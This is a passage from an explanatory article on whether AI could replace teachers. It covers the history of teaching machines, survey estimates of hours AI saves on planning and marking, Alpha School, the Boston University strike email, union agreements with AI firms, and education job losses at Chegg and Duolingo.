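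Exams also give students a reason to learn. In Contractor and Reyes's model, students' own effort matters again once AI can no longer produce the work that earns the grade. Of 15 instructors in Boston who described their response to AI, 13 had changed their courses, most often by moving work and tests into class. But a two-hour exam can't test whether a student can develop an argument over several weeks. One computer science professor in Boston had been known for lively discussions of articles that students read at home. After failing to persuade them not to use AI, the professor switched to "more boring, straightforward in-class assessments".

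## Could AI replace teachers?

Students now give chatbots work set by teachers and lecturers, but chatbots can also do part of the teachers' own jobs, such as drafting lesson plans or explaining fractions outside school hours. No official statistics seem to show that schoolteachers have lost their jobs to AI so far, although some companies that sell homework help and language lessons have cut staff and partly blamed AI. If AI halved the time teachers spend on planning and marking, it would free roughly five or six hours a week. Governments and managers would have a large say in whether that meant shorter weeks, better lessons or fewer teachers.

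### Teaching machines since the 1920s

Sidney Pressey, a psychologist at Ohio State University, built a machine in the 1920s that showed multiple-choice questions in a small window. The student pressed one of four keys, and on one setting the next question appeared only after a right answer. Pressey wrote in 1926 that the device would relieve teachers of drill and leave them freer for "inspirational and thought-stimulating activities". Few schools bought it, and he gave up the work in 1932.

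B. F. Skinner, a Harvard psychologist, took up the idea of teaching machines after visiting his daughter's arithmetic class in 1953. The pupils all worked at the same pace and had to wait to find out whether their answers were right. Skinner's machine broke a subject into very small steps. A pupil wrote an answer, uncovered the correct one and moved on at once. In a 1958 article in *Science*, he denied that machines would replace teachers and called them "capital equipment to be used by teachers to save time and labor". But he also thought each teacher would probably have to take more students.

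In *Teaching Machines* (2021), Audrey Watters blames much of the machines' failure on business. Pressey and Skinner both depended on manufacturers who were slow to produce the machines and unsure that anyone would buy them. Watters argues that today's educational software still uses the ideas behind the machines, such as instant feedback and letting pupils work at their own pace.

The historian Larry Cuban found a similar pattern with film, radio and television in *Teachers and Machines* (1986). Promoters promised a revolution (Thomas Edison predicted in 1922 that films would largely replace textbooks), most teachers made little use of the equipment, and the promoters blamed the teachers. Cuban thought the teachers' choices were sensible. One adult has to keep about thirty pupils in order and cover a syllabus in fixed periods. A blackboard helps with that, but a film that has to be ordered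 weeks ahead does not.

Generative AI fares better than earlier classroom technologies by Cuban's account, because a teacher can use it alone at home without changing anything in the classroom. American teachers mostly use it this way. In Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a survey of 2,232 public-school teachers, 37% used AI to prepare lessons at least once a month, while 14% used it for one-to-one instruction. Cuban's history is a weaker guide to what would happen if schools reorganised themselves around AI, since a film, unlike AI, could not answer a pupil's question.

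In 1998, as universities were starting to put courses online, David Noble, a historian at York University in Toronto, raised the question of lecturers' jobs. His essay "Digital Diploma Mills" argued that once a lecturer's material was on the university's computers, administrators could claim it, watch how the lecturer taught, and hire cheaper people to deliver the course. He had studied factory automation, where managers used machines to take over skilled workers' knowledge as well as their labour. His colleagues at York had recently held a two-month strike and, by his account, won a veto over the automation of their teaching.

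Universities kept their lecturers, but American universities came to rely on cheaper ones. The American Association of University Professors reports that 68% of academic staff had neither tenure nor a prospect of it in 2021, up from 47% in 1987. Online courses can't explain much of this shift, because it began before they existed.

### Teaching at lower cost

The economic case for replacing teachers starts with chatbots being cheaper than human tutors. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, estimated in 2024 that the world would need 44 million more primary and secondary teachers by 2030. A school that can't find a qualified physics teacher may have to choose between using an AI tutor and not offering physics.

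In *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher*, a commentary in Fortune, Korchevskyi (2026) expects, based on the same prices, that every child will soon have an AI tutor, and thinks some may have no human one. This contrasts with the worry that only wealthy children will have AI tools.

The weakness of the economic case is that explaining things is only part of what a teacher does in class. In the OECD's 2024 survey of lower secondary teachers, whose pupils are mostly aged about 11 to 15, teachers spent an average of 15% of class time keeping order, two percentage points more than in 2018. OECD's *Results from TALIS 2024* (2025) profiles Jorge Enrique Mora Chacón, a social studies teacher in Costa Rica, who says that when a student hasn't eaten or has been thrown out by their parents, it is not the time to start teaching the Cold War. Nathan Peterson, who teaches history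 in Hawaii, remembers teaching some pupils in the room and others online after the pandemic closures, and said the ones at home "were maybe playing video games or eating cereal".

A pupil alone with an AI tutor is in much the same position as Peterson's pupils at home. In the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy's tutor, the median pupil sent it no messages on most practice days, even though the sessions took place in school.

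Alpha School, a private chain that began in Austin, Texas, has gone further than most schools in moving lessons to software. Its pupils do about two hours of academic work a day on software that adapts to their answers, and spend the rest of the day on projects and practical skills. The school says its pupils learn twice as fast as others, but that claim rests on its own analysis of their test scores. Families at the Austin campus pay around $40,000 a year, so the pupils would probably do well at most schools. A fair test would compare them with similar children elsewhere, ideally children who applied and lost a lottery for places.

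Alpha is also poor evidence that AI makes schooling cheaper. It still employs adults to motivate and supervise the children, and it advertises six-figure salaries for these "guides". Its Austin fees are more than twice what American public schools spend per pupil on average. People behind Alpha applied to run a tuition-free online charter school in Pennsylvania, but the state rejected the application in January 2025 and called the AI teaching model "untested".

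Schools of this kind are still spreading. Newman (2026) reports in a conservative magazine article, *Chicago Opens First “Teacher-Free” AI School as Global Push Accelerates*, that a Chicago campus is using AI in place of traditional teachers. "Teacher-free" is an overstatement, since the claim covers only academic subjects.

American officials and the public seem less keen on replacing teachers entirely. Linda McMahon, the US education secretary, visited Alpha's Austin school and praised AI as an individual tutor, but *AI cannot replace teachers, says US Education Secretary* (IANS, 2026) quotes her as saying that it "cannot replace a teacher in the classroom". Another American city paused a plan to put a humanoid robot in its schools after a public backlash, according to *What an abandoned plan for a robot TA means for AI* (Norden, 2026).

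### How many hours AI could free

A more modest and more popular view is that AI should take over planning and marking and leave the teaching to teachers. Pressey made much the same promise a century ago. In *AI Won't Replace Great Teachers*, a post for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, Gardner (2026) compares AI with the calculator and the internet and expects the best teachers to be those who learn to use it well. How much handing over planning and marking would help depends on how many hours they take.

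The OECD's survey, known as TALIS, is the best international source. It asks teachers how long they spent on each task in their most recent full working week. An OECD note on France gives these figures for full-time lower secondary teachers:

| Hours a week | OECD average | France |
|---|---|---|
| All work | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Teaching | 22.7 | 20.1 |
| Preparing lessons | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Marking | 4.6 | 5.3 |
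| Administration | 3.0 | 1.5 |

On average, then, planning and marking take 12 hours. If AI halved both, a teacher would get back

$$\frac{7.4 + 4.6}{2} = 6 \text{ hours}$$

or 15% of a 41-hour week.

Six hours is probably a little too high. Teachers estimate the hours they spend on each task separately, and these estimates add up to far more than the total they report. The OECD therefore also gives each task as a share of the summed hours, which puts planning at 14% and marking at 9%. Half of that 23% of a 41-hour week is 4.7 hours. A reasonable estimate is between five and six hours.

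In a 2025 Gallup survey, the 32% of American teachers who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. Gallup multiplied this by the 37.4 weeks in an average teaching contract and reported that AI saved these teachers six weeks a year.

That would mean AI had already roughly halved the time they spend on planning and marking, which is hard to believe when only 16% of all teachers used AI for grading even once a month. On the OECD's average hours, a teacher who got no help with marking would have to save 5.9 of the 10.4 hours spent on planning and administration, or 57%.

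Gallup's method could overstate the time teachers save by using AI. Teachers estimated the saving for each of six tasks to the nearest half hour, and Gallup added up the estimates. In TALIS, teachers' estimates for individual tasks add up to about 52 hours a week, although the same teachers put their total working week at 41. If Gallup's total were inflated by the same proportion, the true saving would be about 4.6 hours. Gallup did subtract time where AI made a task slower, and it removed the most extreme answers. But nobody timed the teachers, and a teacher who uses AI to make four versions of a worksheet may count the hours it would have taken to write all four by hand, even though they would have written only one without AI.

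A randomised trial in England found a much smaller saving. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods, reported in December 2024 that science teachers given ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent 31% less time than other teachers preparing lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13. This saved 25 minutes a week, because the trial covered only those classes. A 31% cut to all 7.4 hours of planning would save about 2.3 hours. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the saving may now be larger. The trial's figure comes from comparing groups of teachers, rather than from anyone guessing how long a week's work would take without AI.

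Averages for weekly users also leave out the many teachers who use AI rarely or never. Across all teachers, Gallup estimates 2.3 hours a week in schools with an AI policy and 1.7 in schools without one. AI use seems to have stopped spreading. In the 2025 survey, 60% of teachers had used AI for work that school year. A year later, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) put the figure for educators at 59%, though the two groups may be defined slightly differently.

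In TALIS, 52% of teachers said that too much administrative work was a source of stress, compared with 40% for marking and 35% for lesson preparation. Yet administration takes only about three hours a week, so using AI to fill in forms might improve the job more than the time saved would suggest.

### Who keeps the time

Brenan reports that 64% of the educators who used AI said it gave them more time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. In the blog post *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It*, education consultant Utecht (2026) adds that 7% said it took time away from them. Utecht mainly worries that school leaders will fill the time saved with something else.

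They could fill it with more lessons. On the OECD's averages, each hour of teaching comes with about 0.53 hours of planning and marking, so the two together take 34.7 hours a week. If AI halved the planning and marking, a teacher could teach *h* hours in the same time, where

$$h\left(1 + \frac{0.53}{2}\right) = 34.7$$

This gives *h* ≈ 27.4 hours instead of 22.7. A school could then cover the same timetable with about 17% fewer teachers, without AI teaching any lessons. Employers in other fields can merge jobs in the same way when AI takes over some of the tasks. The change would be hard on the remaining teachers, because an hour of teaching is more tiring than an hour at a desk, and 31% of teachers already say that having too many lessons to teach causes them stress.

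Schools short of teachers would be the most tempted to use AI in place of teachers, and they might have good reason. A school that has 83 physics and mathematics teachers but needs 100 could use AI instead of unqualified substitutes.

Experience so far suggests that teachers mostly fill the time they save with other work. The OECD found that full-time teachers worked almost half an hour a week longer in 2024 than in 2018, and spent about half an hour more on planning, even though 36% had used AI in the past year. In Singapore, three in four teachers use AI, and teachers now spend less time teaching and marking than they did in 2018. But Tushara reports in *S'pore teachers teach and mark less, but work longer* that their total week grew from 46 hours to 47.3 as other duties expanded. The survey doesn't show whether AI contributed to these changes.

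Teachers' duties outside lessons also limit how much time AI can save them. *Japan’s Teachers Work Longest Hours in OECD* reports that junior high school teachers in Japan work 55.1 hours a week but teach for only 17.8 of them. They spend 5.6 hours supervising clubs and other activities, compared with an OECD average of 1.7, and software can't do that supervision for them. AI could help more with their 5.2 hours of administration, but only 17% of Japanese teachers had used it.

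Planning is also part of how new teachers learn the job. The OECD found that teachers in their first five years spend over half an hour a week more on it than those with more than ten years' experience. Early-career teachers were the heaviest users of AI in Gallup's 2025 survey, at 69%. They stand to save the most time, but a teacher who has never worked out why a lesson might confuse students may be worse at noticing when it does. No study seems to have tested this.

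### Money and control over staff

Noble argued that employers can use technology against their staff whether or not it teaches well. Neil Selwyn, an education researcher at Monash University in Australia, makes a related point in *Should Robots Replace Teachers?* (2019). He treats the title's question as a matter of values and politics that better robots can't settle, because it depends on what people want education to be.

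The best-known case comes from a strike at Boston University. In March 2024, two days after graduate workers stopped work, Stan Sclaroff, the dean of arts and sciences, emailed professors a list of ways to keep courses going. He suggested combining discussion groups on Zoom, setting written reflections, and using generative AI tools "to give feedback or facilitate 'discussion' on readings or assignments", according to The Daily Free Press, the student newspaper, which verified the email.

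The suggestion caused an outcry. Inside Higher Ed reported the university's reply that neither it nor Sclaroff believed AI could replace its teaching assistants, and that he had only been listing tools professors might use "to offset the absence of a striking teaching assistant". But a tool that is plainly worse than an assistant can still get a class through a few weeks. Strikes by assistants put pressure on a university largely because classes stop, so even a temporary substitute could weaken them.

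A philosopher at the university told Leiter Reports (2024), a philosophy blog, that the fuss over AI had hidden the more important issue. The dean was encouraging almost any method of keeping discussion classes running, including bringing in workers from elsewhere, which the philosopher called union busting. AI was only one of these methods, and the university could have tried to break the strike without it. It is unclear whether any professor followed the AI suggestion, and two told the student newspaper that they would not.

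Since then, teachers' unions have mostly tried to set terms for AI rather than keep it out. The American Federation of Teachers signed an agreement with Microsoft on 9 September 2026, which its president called "iron-clad". *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), a World Socialist Web Site article openly hostile to the union's leaders, gives a less flattering account of the terms. Microsoft may not train its AI models on data from students and teachers, but the agreement excludes general products such as Microsoft 365 and Copilot, which schools use every day. School districts get the protections only if they ask for them, and the agreement lapses after two years. None of the terms the article lists protects teaching jobs.

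The same article reports that the union's AI training academy has a five-year budget of $23 million, of which Microsoft provides $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000. The academy aims to train 400,000 educators, so the companies are paying less than $60 for each one, which is cheap if it makes their products the ones teachers know. The union says it approached the companies, but it now depends on them for the academy's funding while negotiating with at least one of them over the rules.

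Other unions have been more combative. In November 2026 American education unions attacked Google's reported decision to require schools to adopt its AI tools to keep using its search and education services. *Education unions condemn Google's attempt to force AI into schools* (2026), from Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, describes the American unions' objection as one about democratic decision-making. If the reports are right, many schools would have little choice about adopting the tools, whatever their teachers thought of them.

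California has gone beyond voluntary agreements with a 2024 law that requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a qualified person. This rules out courses with no human instructor. But a college could still comply by giving one instructor 200 students and a chatbot to answer their questions, so the law doesn't protect the number of teaching jobs.

### When students find out

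Students have objected to discovering AI in courses they thought a person was teaching. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that Ella Stapleton, a business student at Northeastern University in Boston, had found signs of ChatGPT in her professor's lecture notes, including what looked like an instruction to the chatbot. The course materials restricted students' use of AI. She asked the university to refund more than $8,000 in tuition, and it refused.

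The Guardian reported a similar dispute at the University of Staffordshire in November 2025. Students on a government-funded programming course complained that much of the teaching consisted of AI-generated slides, some with an AI voiceover whose accent briefly turned Spanish mid-lesson. One pointed out that students who handed in AI-generated work could be expelled. Cameron Edgar, a union representative in the Boston strike, had made the same complaint in 2024, accusing the university there of planning to sell students what amounted to plagiarised feedback.

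In both courses, a human lecturer did less of the work than students thought they had paid for but was still in charge, so AI did not fully replace the teacher.

Surveys suggest that students object to some uses of AI by teachers more than others. In Gallup's 2025 report, 51% of American school pupils thought teachers should be allowed to use AI for tasks such as planning lessons, and 20% disagreed. For grading, the split was 39% to 31%. In *To Use or Not to Use*, Gao, Zhang and Chen (2026) analysed answers from 156 university students and found worries about lecturers using AI to teach and to grade, mostly about its effect on the quality of teaching. Some students approved of lecturers using AI but not of students using it, and others held the opposite view.

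### What educators expect

Most published surveys of teachers focus more on their worries for pupils than on their own jobs. Gaines (2026), in *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet*, reports an NPR/Ipsos poll in which most American schoolteachers said AI would affect education more than the internet or computers had. Many used AI to save time, but a majority worried that it was making it harder for students to learn to think for themselves. Gallup found in 2025 that half of teachers expected AI to reduce their workload. Of those who had used it, 56% favoured AI in schools, compared with 16% of those who hadn't.

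University staff also seem to reject replacement, but the evidence is thin. *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* (2026) asked lecturers how AI should relate to traditional teaching. It reports that 61.5% wanted a balance of the two, 30.8% wanted AI to complement traditional methods, and 7.7% would let AI replace those methods in some contexts. These percentages are consistent with a group of 13 people. The paper also reports that nobody endorsed full replacement, but that wasn't one of the available answers.

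Teaching assistants have more reason to worry, since they do the work that is easiest to hand over to AI: running exercise sessions, answering routine questions and giving first comments on drafts. *GenAI Integration into Engineering Education* (Kozan, Keles and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven assistants on an introductory computing course, who had watched their students use Microsoft's Copilot in the sessions they led. One said that "some people will lose their jobs", but meant workers in general. Some thought software engineers were safe but jobs that need little creative thinking were not. No one in the published interview applies this to teaching assistants.

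Students in the course used Copilot less as the term went on. The lecturer thought this was partly because the textbook and notes gave them exact answers faster. This is some reassurance for the teaching assistants, though it is only one course.

### Education jobs lost so far

The clearest job losses are at companies that sell help with learning. Chegg, an American homework-help company, announced in October 2025 that it would cut 388 jobs, about 45% of its staff, and blamed AI and a fall in visitors from Google. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, let go about a tenth of its contractors around the start of 2024 and said AI was part of the reason. Both explanations come from the companies, which may prefer to blame AI rather than themselves, but Chegg's is easy to believe because its customers could get answers free from a chatbot.

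Chegg's students left on their own, without any school or university deciding to replace anyone. Public schools are much less exposed to that, since children have to attend and parents want somewhere safe for them during the day. Private tutors are closer to Chegg's position, and because many are self-employed, official figures would be slow to show any fall in their bookings.

It would be hard to separate AI's effect on school staffing from other causes. Many American districts have been losing students, and federal pandemic aid, which had paid for extra staff, ran out in 2024. A district that cuts jobs for these reasons may also buy AI tools to help the remaining teachers cope. Counting such cuts as AI replacing teachers would overstate AI's effect, unless the tools made the cuts bearable.

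Universities could reduce teaching work without dismissing anybody. Graduate assistants usually have appointments of a term or a year, so a department that wants to go from ten to seven can appoint fewer next time. These cuts would hardly appear in unemployment figures, just as graduates whom firms never hire don't appear there. The number of students per assistant and per teacher would show the change sooner, if universities and school districts publish it.
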